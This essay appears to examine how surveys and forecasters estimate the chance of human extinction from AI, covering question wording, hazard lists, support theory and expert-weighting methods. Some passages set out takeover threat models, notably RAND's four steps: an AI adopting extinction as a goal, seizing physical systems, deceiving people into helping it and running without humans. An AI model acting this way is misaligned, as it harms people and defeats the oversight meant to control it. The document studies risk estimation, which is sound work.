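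Other polls do not fit the lower AI figure well. In April 2023, 46% of Americans told YouGov that they were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. That would be odd if most Americans thought that outcome less likely than a given baby becoming president. But YouGov asked about concern rather than probability, and it did not limit its sample to college graduates.

Researchers can test formats more directly by asking about rare events whose frequency they know. Karger gave the example of people killed by lightning or by a falling fridge. If one way of asking gets more accurate answers, there is some reason to use it for extinction too. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, announced that the Forecasting Research Institute planned research of this kind (the XPT is the tournament). The Institute wanted to find out whether top forecasters'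 judgements of tiny probabilities contradict one another, and whether they are accurate in simulated worlds where the researchers know the truth. It was also testing new ways of asking for such probabilities. It raised the possibility of borrowing a method from the study of the senses, in which people say only whether a risk is higher or lower than, for example, that of being struck by lightning.

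A year later, Karger described a large experiment led by Pavel Atanasov. Some ways of asking were producing more accurate low-probability forecasts than others, but the team had only a few hundred people's answers and did not know whether the result would last. Up to November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute had announced other projects on the Effective Altruism Forum, including a panel of AI experts and a benchmark for forecasting by AI, but had not posted results from this experiment there.

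The answer matters for policy as well as for surveys. Morris mentions an argument by some advocates of the precautionary principle, the idea that society should guard against grave dangers even when the evidence is uncertain. They argue that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, governments should treat the smaller estimate as though it were the larger. Stan Pinsent replied in a comment that people are more likely to say 0.001% when they should say 0.000001% than the reverse, because they rarely think about anything as unlikely as 0.000001%. That may be true of people who answer in percentages, but it is less convincing for people who have just read a list of very rare events, since some of Karger's respondents chose the lowest number offered.

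Even a format that worked perfectly for lightning might fail for AI. People can reason about lightning from what happened last year, and researchers can correct their mistakes. Karger suggested approaching the harder cases gradually, for instance by asking for the chance that lightning will kill a random person in 50 years' time. Past deaths are still relevant to that question, but less so, because buildings, medicine and the weather may have changed. The researchers would have to wait 50 years to score the answers, but they could learn sooner whether a format that makes people consistent about this year's lightning also makes them consistent about the future.

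## How a list of causes divides up the probability

An estimate of the risk from AI may depend on how the question divides up the ways humanity could end, even when the answer scale stays the same. A researcher can list the causes as AI and "something else", or replace "something else" with nuclear war, pandemics and eight other hazards. Both lists cover every possibility, so a consistent person would give AI the same share of the danger in each.

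### Naming the parts

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in *Support Theory* (1994) that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. If A is the possibility in question and B is the alternative, the judged probability of A is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

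where s(A) and s(B) are the support for each. Someone whose support is 1 for "AI will end humanity this century" and 19 for "it won't" would answer 5%.

Support tends to grow when a description names its parts. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, give the example of homicide (H), which consists of homicide by an acquaintance (Ha) and homicide by a stranger (Hs). According to the theory,

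s(H) ≤ s(Ha or Hs) ≤ s(Ha) + s(Hs)

All three expressions cover the same deaths, but naming acquaintances and strangers may remind people of cases they had overlooked or make those cases harder to ignore. By the same logic, "extinction from rogue AI, AI-designed weapons or any other use of AI" should seem more likely than "extinction from AI". Naming the parts of the alternative has the opposite effect, so replacing "something else" with ten named hazards should make AI seem a less likely cause.

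Judging possibilities one at a time can make them all seem too likely, because the alternatives to each go unnamed. Koehler and colleagues told 115 Stanford students and staff that certain undergraduates were all majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology. Each question named one course that an undergraduate had taken and asked for the probability of one major, and the questionnaire covered every combination of course and major. The probabilities of the four majors should add up to 100%, but only 7 of the 115 participants had totals of 100% or less. Other researchers have found excessive totals among physicians and options traders.

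The totals were higher for statistics and Western civilisation, which seemed relevant to all four majors, than for physics and French literature. People responded as though evidence could make all four majors more likely at once, which is impossible. Extinction hazards can all become more likely at once, because the chance that humanity survives can fall. News that governments handle emergencies badly could reasonably raise a person's estimates for AI, nuclear war and pandemics together, though it could not raise every hazard's share of the total danger.

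### Missing branches

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. In an experiment that Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published in 1978, college students looked at fault trees of reasons why a car might not start. One group saw the full tree, which had six named branches and one for "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the named branches missing. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch on their tree.

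If the students had noticed which causes were missing from the list, they would have moved those failures to "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports how far short they fell, along with results from professional mechanics.

| Who judged | Missing branches | "Other" in the full tree | What "other" should have become | What people gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
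| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Participants assigned most of the missing failures to the remaining named branches. Among students, for example, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. The mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience, did only somewhat better. The groups that saw shortened trees had only 16 to 29 people each, but the shortfalls are large and all in the same direction.

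In a second study, students who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely overall to fail to start. The original paper, *Fault trees: Sensitivity of estimated failure probabilities to problem representation*, reports that a branch seemed more important when the researchers showed it as two branches.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible reasons for the neglect. Missing causes may not come to mind (availability). People may think of them but put them under a heading they can see, as a driver might count a bad starter motor as a battery problem (ambiguity). Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes (credibility). That trust is sensible in an opinion poll, because a pollster who lists eleven threats to humanity has presumably tried not to leave out the biggest.

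If people judge the causes of extinction the way they judge the causes of car trouble, they would see more danger in AI when a survey named it than when the survey listed only nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and "something else".

### Equal shares by default

People's probability judgments tend to depend on how many categories the possibilities are divided into, an effect called partition dependence. *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting* (2025) illustrates it with the S&P 500, an index of American share prices. One group judges the probability that the index will finish the year above or below 7,000. Another group judges the probability that it will finish below 6,500, from 6,500 to 7,000, or above 7,000. Experiments on similar questions suggest that the first group will give "above 7,000" a much higher probability.

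Support theory can explain this, since dividing "below 7,000" in two should raise its support. Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich gave a different explanation in 2003, which Fox and Robert Clemen developed in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005). They suggest that people start by giving every category the same probability, called the ignorance prior, and then adjust too little for what they know. Fox and Clemen found that ambiguous categories and reminders of overlooked causes could not fully account for their results.

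Wording can suggest categories even without a list. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two possibilities, yes and no, while "Which day will be hottest?" suggests seven. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated several of Fox and Rottenstreich's studies with 603 Americans. The table shows the median answers beside the probability each event would have if the many possibilities were equally likely.

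| Event | Yes-or-no wording | Wording that suggests many possibilities | Equal shares among the many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is next week's hottest day | 24% | 15% | 14% |
| Michigan wins a seven-team league | 20% | 15% | 14% |
| IBM's share price rises most of 30 | 10% | 5% | 3% |
| The hottest day is a weekday | 60% | 71% | 71% |
| An applicant gets one of 10 jobs for 100 people | 70% | 50% | 10% |

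Answers to the weekday question rose, which rules out the explanation that thinking of many possibilities simply lowers people's answers. Five of the seven days are weekdays, so equal shares would give 71%. The difference for IBM could have been due to chance, and most effects were weaker than in 2003.

Ding and Feldman also offered participants a choice between $10 for certain and $50 if IBM's shares rose the most. In the original study, which used General Motors, 23% chose the bet after the yes-or-no wording and 11% after the other wording. Ding and Feldman found no reliable difference (21% and 24%), although their participants knew the money was imaginary. So there is better evidence that wording changes the numbers people state than that it changes what they do.

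A card game shows that people readily count possibilities, and that what they can see affects which ones they count. *Partition–Edit–Count*, by Fox and Levav, describes an experimenter who dealt five cards, one of them an ace, giving two to a visitor at a student centre and three to himself. He looked at his own hand and turned up two cards that were not the ace. He could always find two such cards, so the chance that he held the ace was still three in five. But most people answered one in three, apparently because they could see three face-down cards and he had one of them. When he pointed to the two cards and said they were not the ace, instead of turning them up, the share who answered one in three fell from 66% to 48%.

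This matters for lists with silly options, such as YouGov's, which includes a zombie apocalypse. People who rule out zombies at once may drop them from the count, as people did with the face-up cards, and then the option would have little effect on the probability they give AI.

Fox and Clemen found that the pull towards equal shares was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even top experts in decision analysis were susceptible. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports that the effect remains when people give a range instead of a single number.

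### AI's share in three lists

One way to express this idea mathematically is

judged odds of A = (n_A / n_B)^(1−w) × (support odds)^w

where n_A is the number of categories that belong to A and n_B is the number that belong to everything else. The support odds are how strong the evidence for A seems compared with the evidence for everything else. The weight w runs from 0, for someone who only counts categories, to 1, for someone who only considers evidence.

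Imagine asking a man which hazard would be responsible if humanity died out this century. He finds the evidence for AI half as strong as the evidence for all other causes together, so his support odds are 0.5. If he considered only evidence, he would give AI a third of the risk. Suppose instead that w is 0.5. When the only alternative is "something else", each side has one category and the odds are

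(1/1)^0.5 × 0.5^0.5 ≈ 0.71

which is a share of 0.71/1.71, or 41%. If the list consists of AI and three other named hazards, the odds are (1/3)^0.5 × 0.5^0.5 ≈ 0.41, and AI's share is 29%. With ten other hazards, the odds are about 0.22 and the share is 18%. The man's evidence is the same each time.

The table repeats the calculation for other weights. Its last row uses a model from *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* that adds support and equal shares instead of multiplying odds. A simple version averages one third and the equal share.

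| How people judge | AI or something else | AI and three others | AI and ten others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence only (w = 1) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Mostly evidence (w = 0.9) | 35% | 32% | 30% |
| Half and half (w = 0.5) | 41% | 29% | 18% |
| Counting only (w = 0) | 50% | 25% | 9% |
| Average of evidence and equal shares | 42% | 29% | 21% |

These figures are only illustrative, because the support odds are invented and nobody appears to have measured w for extinction risks. The two models give similar results here, so the choice between them matters far less than the value of w. If w is near 0.9 for AI specialists and closer to 0.5 for the public, a long list would barely change the specialists' figure but would halve the public's.

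Splitting AI into two categories can also raise its share. On a list with three other hazards, replacing "AI" with "AI acting on its own" and "people misusing AI" gives AI two of the five categories. At w = 0.5, its share would rise from 29% to 37%.

The formula cannot explain all of the fault-tree results. It predicts that replacing four categories with one will cut their combined odds by a factor of four at most, and only if people ignore the evidence completely. The students' odds fell more than five-fold with both shortened trees, so something besides equal shares must have affected them, perhaps forgotten causes or trust in the diagram. The mechanics' odds fell 2.9-fold, which is consistent with a weight of about 0.24, but that figure comes from two groups of 13 and 16 people.

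A longer list of hazards can reduce AI's share of the total risk without reducing the probability of extinction from AI, because the total may rise. If the man puts the total chance of extinction at 5%, a 41% share gives AI about 2%. If listing ten other hazards reduces AI's share to 18% but he raises the total to 11%, AI's probability is still about 2%. He might well raise the total, since people who saw more branches of the fault tree thought a failure was more likely.

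### Do the parts add up?

Most surveys about AI don't ask people to divide up a fixed total. Participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave separate forecasts for each hazard and for all causes together, so comparing the two gives a rough check on their consistency. A post by Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute lists the superforecasters' medians for 2100.

| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction |
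|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered and natural pathogens | 1.8% | 0.012% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.004% |
| Sum of the named causes | 8.0% | 0.47% |
| Their answer for any cause | 9.05% | 1% |

Support theory suggests that the probabilities given for the listed causes should add up to more than the probability given for the outcome from any cause. Their sum was slightly smaller for catastrophes and less than half as large for extinction. Taken literally, this means that superforecasters thought causes missing from the table were more likely than AI to end humanity. Some may have been thinking of climate change or of technologies nobody has invented yet. But such a large remainder is surprising given the fault-tree results, because people usually assign too little probability to unnamed causes.

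A better explanation may be that the medians for individual hazards need not add up to the median total. For example, three forecasters might each give a different one of three hazards a 0.9% chance of ending humanity and the other two 0.1% each. Each forecaster would consistently put the total at 1.1%, but the median for every hazard would be 0.1%, so the medians would add up to only 0.3%. The pathogen estimates also came from a separate survey, which not everyone answered.

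The domain experts' catastrophe figures look more like what support theory predicts. Their 12% for AI and 8% for nuclear war add up to their 20% for any cause, which leaves nothing for pandemics. But a different group of experts supplied each figure, so the mismatch could reflect disagreement between groups rather than inconsistency in anyone's beliefs.

AI's share of the extinction risk depends heavily on which total one uses. The superforecasters' 0.38% for AI is 38% of their answer for any cause but 81% of the sum of the named causes. Someone could therefore cite the 81% to claim that AI makes up most of the risk, or the 38% to deny it.

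### "A technology" and AI

YouGov's polls allow a similar check on the public. In its survey of 2,177 American adult citizens from February 18 to March 1, 2026, 41% were concerned that "a technology" will end the human race, while 45% were not. In another YouGov poll, which ended on April 2, 45% were concerned that AI would end it. AI is a technology, so the figure for technology should have been at least as high as the figure for AI, but it was four points lower.

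That is the direction support theory predicts, but the evidence is weak. Different people answered the two polls, a month apart. If each poll had a margin of error of about 3 points, a four-point gap is about the largest that chance would normally produce. The earlier questions about AI in the April poll could also have raised concern.

The contrast is greater for nuclear weapons. They are also a technology, and 66% of Americans were concerned about them in YouGov's April 2023 poll. Concern may have fallen since then, but probably not by 25 points. More likely, few people think of nuclear weapons when they read "a technology". The 2026 survey also asked about computers, smartphones, television and social media, which would make many people think of consumer electronics. AI fits more naturally with those products, which may be why naming it made so little difference.

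### Causes that overlap

All of these calculations treat every extinction as having one cause, but many of the ways AI might kill everyone involve another hazard on the list. Tournament teams suggested that AI could design or release a pathogen, help start a nuclear war or attack supply chains. One team expected armies to adopt AI without properly understanding it, and thought this made nuclear war more likely over time.

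Suppose that two forecasters agree on the chance of four kinds of extinction by 2100:

- AI systems acting on their own: 1%
- A virus that terrorists design with AI's help: 1%
- A virus that people design without AI: 1%
- Nuclear war without AI: 1%

The total risk from AI, pandemics and nuclear war is 4%. One forecaster counts the AI-assisted virus as a pandemic and reports a 1% risk from AI. The other counts it as an AI disaster and reports 2%. They seem to disagree by a factor of two but have the same beliefs about what will happen. A third forecaster might count the virus under both headings, since both AI and a pathogen would have caused the deaths. That forecaster's figures for the three causes would add up to 5%, more than the total, without any error of judgement.

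Blaming AI only for disasters that would not have happened without it doesn't prevent double counting. Under this rule, the virus would count as a pandemic if AI merely saved the terrorists a week, and as AI if they could never have made it by themselves. But in the second case, the disaster wouldn't have happened without the virus either. The rule also becomes harder to apply as AI spreads. Once most biologists use AI for most of their work, nobody can easily say what a particular group would have managed without it. Estimates of "AI risk" could then rise because more disasters would involve AI, even if the chance of extinction stayed the same.

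AI could also make other hazards less dangerous. One tournament team argued that AI might make a nuclear first strike harder as well as easier, and might help scientists develop countermeasures against biological weapons. If AI prevented a pandemic that would otherwise have killed everyone, the benefit would appear in a list as a lower risk from pandemics, while the figure for AI would include only the harm.

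Listing AI-assisted pandemics separately would make it clear where to count them, but it would also add a category. The fault-tree experiment and the research on equal shares both suggest that people would then give pandemics and AI-assisted pandemics a larger combined share than they had given pandemics alone. In polls that allow three picks, someone worried about an AI-designed virus can already choose AI, a pandemic or both, and the published percentages don't show which respondents had the same disaster in mind.

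## Elicitation designs that can be defended

Agreed rules for counting overlapping causes would stop forecasters from disagreeing about labels, but would not show whose estimates were right. Insurers can check a flood risk model against flood records. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a workshop of 22 experts found no equivalent check for AI catastrophes, which have not happened and the models are supposed to help prevent. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), from the news site Axios, states that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity.

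Even so, some ways of producing an estimate are better than others. Without waiting until 2100, researchers can check four things:

- whether a person's estimates are coherent
- whether they survive irrelevant changes of wording and order
- whether the people who make them do well on related questions that resolve
- whether others can inspect the reasons

An estimate could pass all four tests and still be wrong.

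### Do the numbers fit together?

Suppose a woman gives the probabilities in the second column below, and researchers assign each possible extinction to a single cause.

| Extinction by 2100 | Her answers | Keeping her total | Keeping her parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 3.3% | 10% |
| Nuclear war | 5% | 1.7% | 5% |
| Pandemics | 4% | 1.3% | 4% |
| Climate change | 3% | 1.0% | 3% |
| Other causes | 2% | 0.7% | 2% |
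| Any cause | 8% | 8% | 24% |

Her estimates for the separate causes add up to 24%, three times her total of 8%. She could keep the total and the ratios between the causes, which would lower her estimate for AI to 3.3%, or keep the separate estimates, which would raise her total to 24%. Letting the causes overlap would not make her estimates consistent, because the total would still have to be at least the 10% she gave AI.

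The respondent's estimates don't add up, so she has to change at least one of them, but the arithmetic doesn't determine which. Researchers could ask which answers she thought about most. If she considered each hazard carefully and then wrote 8% for the total because it sounded pessimistic enough, she should probably keep her estimates for the individual hazards. If she started from how hard it would be to kill everyone, she may have more reason to keep the total.

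Bad numbers can also easily be coherent. She could divide every figure in the last column by a thousand and they would still add up. Researchers should check each person's answers for coherence, not a group's medians.

### Does the answer survive irrelevant changes?

An estimate of AI risk should not depend on whether AI comes third or seventh in a list, or on whether people answer with a percentage or with the X in "1 in X". The college graduates' median estimate for AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million after they read examples of rare events. If those examples count as irrelevant, the graduates failed this test.

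It isn't always clear which changes to a question are relevant. Replacing "extinction" with "doom" is relevant because, as Axios notes, some people use "doom" for literal extinction while others include less complete disasters. Adding nuclear war to the page is a harder case. If it only makes the risk from AI look small by comparison, people's estimates should stay the same. But if it reminds someone that AI could help start a nuclear war, they have a reason to raise their estimate.

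A stable answer may still be a poor one, since someone who writes 5% whenever a question sounds serious will be consistent. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes a study in which Bamber and Aspinall asked experts for the same estimate about sea-level rise twice, two years apart, without letting them consult their first answers. An expert whose answer changed could have been guessing both times or learned something in between. AI changes so much in two years that almost anyone would have good reason to revise an estimate, so repeating the question after a few weeks would be better.

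### Do the same people get other questions right?

Researchers can't score forecasts of extinction, so one option is to score the same people's forecasts of AI progress or rare accidents. It is hard to know whether skill at those forecasts carries over to extinction. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on extinction. Beard and colleagues add that superforecasters did significantly worse on questions more than 12 months ahead.

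*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay that opposes using such estimates in government, argues that forecasters' scores are a poor way to detect overestimates of small risks. It compares two hypothetical forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1%. Each forecasts a different set of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. A 95% chance of identifying the better forecaster would require about a hundred million forecasts from each with the logarithmic score, a common way of scoring forecasts, and about a trillion with another, the Brier score.

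The numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters differ on only 1% of events. A test that used only rare events would need far fewer. If a forecaster correctly gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events, the chance that none of them happens is

0.99^300 ≈ 5%

If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of about 300 events and none happens, that is fairly good evidence that the forecaster says 1% too readily. The same test for forecasts of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 events. Track records can therefore be used to detect some exaggeration of small risks, but not, in practice, to tell whether someone is right to say 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 10 million.

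The essay also argues that scoring encourages high estimates. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so a forecaster who is unsure has reason to report the higher end of a range. This isn't necessarily a distortion, because someone who thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% should say about 0.5%, which is 50 times the lower figure.

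### Can others inspect the reasons?

A government that restricts AI because of a 5% estimate should be able to explain the 5% to the people the restriction harms. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that no government could, because forecasters have neither a record of similar events nor a reliable theory to calculate from. Astronomers have both for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts, and they can model how impacts become less frequent as their energy increases.

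Even without a theory, written reasons let other people find mistakes. For example, a reader can see that an estimate assumes human-level AI is fifty years away. Jackson and colleagues recommend recording each assumption with the evidence for it, so that people who maintain a risk model can tell which parts to revise when a more capable AI system or a new kind of cyberattack appears.

People may choose a number first and think of reasons afterwards. Their reasons also rarely determine the number. For example, "AI might deceive the people who run it" is as compatible with a 0.1% chance of extinction as with a 20% chance.

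A single probability also doesn't show how much the person giving it knows. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, explains this with a die. Suppose you have seen three of its six faces, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six faces has a star, so the evidence for rolling a star has a strength of 1/6. Up to four faces could have one, so the "plausibility" of a star is 4/6. If you had to give a single probability, you might say 1/3, the share of stars among the faces you have seen.

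A 25% estimate for extinction from AI could come from someone who is 25% certain it will happen and 75% certain it won't. It could also come from someone who is 0.1% certain it will happen, 0.3% certain it won't, and ignorant about the remaining 99.6%. Lohn suggests asking separately how strong the evidence is on each side. In a survey, this could help show whether a list of hazards changed people's minds about AI or only made them notice how little they knew. However, it produces two numbers that nobody can check instead of one, and a minister dividing a budget would still have to decide how to account for the 99.6% ignorance.

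### Asking the same person more than once

Existing surveys could be improved cheaply by asking about AI alone, then showing people a list of hazards, asking about AI again and publishing both answers. Suppose a man says 10% and then, after seeing the list, 4%. He may have realised that he thinks AI is less dangerous than nuclear war, to which he gave 5%. Or he may have felt that 10% looked alarmist beside the other figures. Researchers could ask him which. The case for joint evaluation is a reason to take his 4% seriously, but not to discard the 10%. Researchers also shouldn't publish the average, 7%, as though it were his opinion.

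Some people will repeat their first answer to avoid seeming inconsistent, which would hide the effect of the list. A second group that sees the list from the start would show how common this is.

Randomising the order of the list takes almost no effort and prevents position from always raising or always lowering the same hazard's ratings. It balances order effects in the group's average but does not make any individual's answer less sensitive to order. With nine hazards, only about 111 people out of 1,000 would judge AI first, too few for a precise comparison with everyone else. A survey mainly about AI could put it first for half the respondents and in a random later position for the rest.

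Researchers can also ask the same person for a percentage and for "1 in X", and point out any conflict between the two answers. Someone who wrote 2% and 1 in 30 million would learn that 2% is 1 in 50, and could choose one answer or replace both. If most people kept the percentage, that would suggest they had not meant 1 in 30 million, though it wouldn't show that the percentage was accurate.

Words are less useful for such small probabilities. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* describes a scale labelled with both words and numbers, which two cancer specialists found much easier than other methods. It also reports that they thought in words more when they were less certain. But they took "improbable" to mean 5% or less, while the scale placed it at around 15%. For extinction, the scale's lowest label, "(almost) impossible", might have to cover everything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a billion.

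A survey could instead narrow the answer by orders of magnitude. It would first ask whether the chance is above or below 1 in 10,000. Someone who says "above" would then be asked the same about 1 in 100, and so on. Three such questions place an estimate in one of eight bands, from "above 1 in 10" to "below 1 in 10 million". People would not have to invent a number or decide how many zeros to write.

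The drawback is that the researchers choose the starting point. People who have no idea may take 1 in 10,000 as a hint, or treat the bands as equally likely, as research on partition dependence suggests. Researchers could test for this by starting some people at 1 in 100 and others at 1 in a million. If the two groups' final answers differed by a factor of a hundred, they would reflect little except the starting point.

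### Comparing AI with a hazard of known frequency

People could also say how many times likelier extinction from AI is than an event whose frequency scientists know fairly well. With Ord's figure of 1 in 120,000 for a large asteroid impact in the next century, someone who thinks that extinction from AI is 500 times as likely as the impact would be giving it a probability of

500 / 120,000 ≈ 0.4%

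The same person could make the comparison in two steps. If they say that extinction from nuclear war is 200 times as likely as the impact, and extinction from AI is ten times as likely as that, their probability for AI comes to 2,000 / 120,000, or about 1.7%. This differs four-fold from the result of the direct comparison, so researchers can use the two results to check whether a person's judgments are coherent. They can also test how well people judge ratios between hazards with known frequencies, such as lightning and wasp stings.

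One objection is that familiar frequencies may mislead people about a new technology. Asteroids hit Earth at much the same rate from century to century, whatever people do, whereas the danger from AI depends on future systems and decisions. People who start from a tiny frequency may adjust their estimates too little, as in Lichtenstein and colleagues' experiment with electrocution and road deaths.

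*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rejects every set of past events that people have used to estimate the risk from AI. It argues that animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents are not evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas-Groff (2023) used sets of past events to calculate starting probabilities for AI takeover or extinction, but encouraged readers to adjust them.

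This criticism applies less directly to the asteroid, which serves as a unit of measurement. People can say that one disaster is 500 times as likely as the other without believing that AI resembles an asteroid, though in practice they may not keep likelihood and resemblance separate. Giving different groups reference hazards of very different frequencies would show whether their answers depend on which one they saw.

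### Scenarios without a headline number

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, examined how AI might kill everyone but did not estimate the chance that it will. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician set out to test the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether AI could succeed if it tried.

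They concluded that launching all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population. But a combination of pathogens could probably be nearly 100% lethal. The main obstacle to extinction would then be reaching communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, but a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

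Readers can dispute any of these steps without first agreeing on a percentage. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that an AI that had taken control would not need to hurry, because people would probably never regain control. If so, isolated communities would be a much smaller obstacle than RAND's team thought, and most of the uncertainty would be about whether AI could take control.

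An argument that leaves out the probability of a catastrophe can still depend on it. Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development because people would lose its benefits to avoid "a potential but highly uncertain catastrophe". Whether that is a good argument depends on how likely the catastrophe is, and "highly uncertain" could describe even a 20% chance of extinction. Readers may also supply a probability themselves. For example, The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) said AI was "currently unlikely" to wipe out humanity on its own.

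### Multiplying the steps

Vermeer's team concluded that AI would need four things to cause extinction. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of key physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running without humans. One could estimate the chance of each and multiply them. If each has a 30% chance, the result is 0.3^4, or about 0.8%.

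That calculation is correct only if the four steps are independent, and they probably aren't. An AI system capable of taking over chemical plants is likely to be good at deceiving people too. Each estimate should therefore assume that the earlier steps have already happened. Someone who gives the first step 30% might then give the others 50%, 70% and 80%, and the product is 8.4%, ten times as high. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume independence. Estimating every connection quickly becomes impractical, because five quantities form ten pairs that might be related, and ten quantities form 45.

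The choice of steps also affects the estimate. If people give a moderate probability to every step they see, dividing one step into three will lower the product. Leaving out a route to disaster also makes the total too low, which is why participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought many current methods give only a lower bound on the risk.

People who agree on the steps can still reach very different answers. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that influenza research would start a pandemic, one by Lipsitch and Inglesby and one by Fouchier. Both used a simple model in which a laboratory worker becomes infected and biosecurity then fails, but their results differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. Because both estimates used the same model, readers could see which inputs caused the difference.

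In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates argues that intuition also misleads people about uncertain steps, because a product is low if any one of its factors is low. If three steps must all happen, and each is equally likely to have a true probability of 50% or 1%, the final risk is 0.25% or less in seven of the eight possible combinations and 12.5% in the other. One person could truthfully say that the risk is most likely tiny, while another could average the eight combinations and report 1.7%. Survey respondents asked for "the probability" should answer 1.7%, but some may well describe the typical case instead.

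#### Steps that resolve before 2100

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for earlier events that would change people's estimates of the risk of extinction from AI. They interviewed 21 specialists and three superforecasters, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their forecasts for 2100. A question was informative if they expected its answer to change those forecasts a lot. The questions that would resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites (p = 0.025).

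Such answers have to satisfy

P(extinction) = P(event) × P(extinction if it happens) + P(no event) × P(extinction if it doesn't)

Part of one question is whether AI systems in some country will stop at least 5% of voters from taking part in a national election by 2030. Suppose a forecaster gives this a 20% chance, and puts the chance of extinction at 10% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Their overall estimate of the chance of extinction should then be 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. An overall estimate of 1% would contradict their other answers.

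In 2030, researchers will be able to check whether people change their estimates as they said they would, without waiting to see whether extinction happens. A forecaster who said they would go to 10% after such an event, but then finds a reason to stay at 3.6%, will have failed the test. The test shows whether people follow their own stated reasoning, but not whether the event makes extinction more likely. The nine-fold figure is also uncertain because there were only eight forecasters, and the method took a great deal of work.

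### Giving more weight to experts who do well

Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, explain a method that the risk analyst Roger Cooke developed for testing experts before combining their answers. Experts answer the questions of interest together with calibration questions from their own field, to which the researchers know the answers or soon will. For each quantity, they give three figures that they think have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being too high. The true value should fall between the lowest and highest figures 90% of the time.

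Over ten questions, an expert should therefore miss about once. If an expert's stated ranges were correct, the probability of three or more misses would be 0.07, of four or more 0.01, and of five or more 0.002. Cooke's method uses a probability of this kind as an accuracy score. It multiplies this by a score for how narrow the ranges are, since anyone can be accurate by giving very wide ranges. Accuracy scores vary far more between experts than narrowness scores do, so narrow ranges can't make up for being wrong. Experts who score below a cutoff get no weight.

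Colson and Cooke examined 33 uses of the method between 2006 and March 2015. Fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate. Weighting experts by performance gave more accurate and more informative results overall than weighting them equally. This is a strong argument against simply averaging the answers of whichever specialists reply.

It is much less clear that the method works for extinction. Beard and colleagues consider it poorly suited because nobody can measure an expert's skill at predicting unprecedented events. Colson and Cooke themselves limit expert judgement to fields with relevant expertise and related measurements. For example, experts estimating how poisonous a new substance is to humans can draw on its effects in other species. They also cite a warning that there may be no predictive expertise when an outcome depends heavily on how people behave.

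Cooke's method also has experts estimate quantities, whereas extinction either happens or doesn't, so the method fits some of the steps better than the final outcome. For instance, experts could estimate how much novice hackers' success at a set task improves when they have access to an AI system. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing such estimates with the results of randomised trials, which AI developers and evaluators already run.

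*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a gentler use of calibration. Experts practise on simple questions, and superforecasters then question their reasoning in a discussion. The procedure follows the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), in which experts debate their differences openly but submit their final answers anonymously, without pressure to agree.

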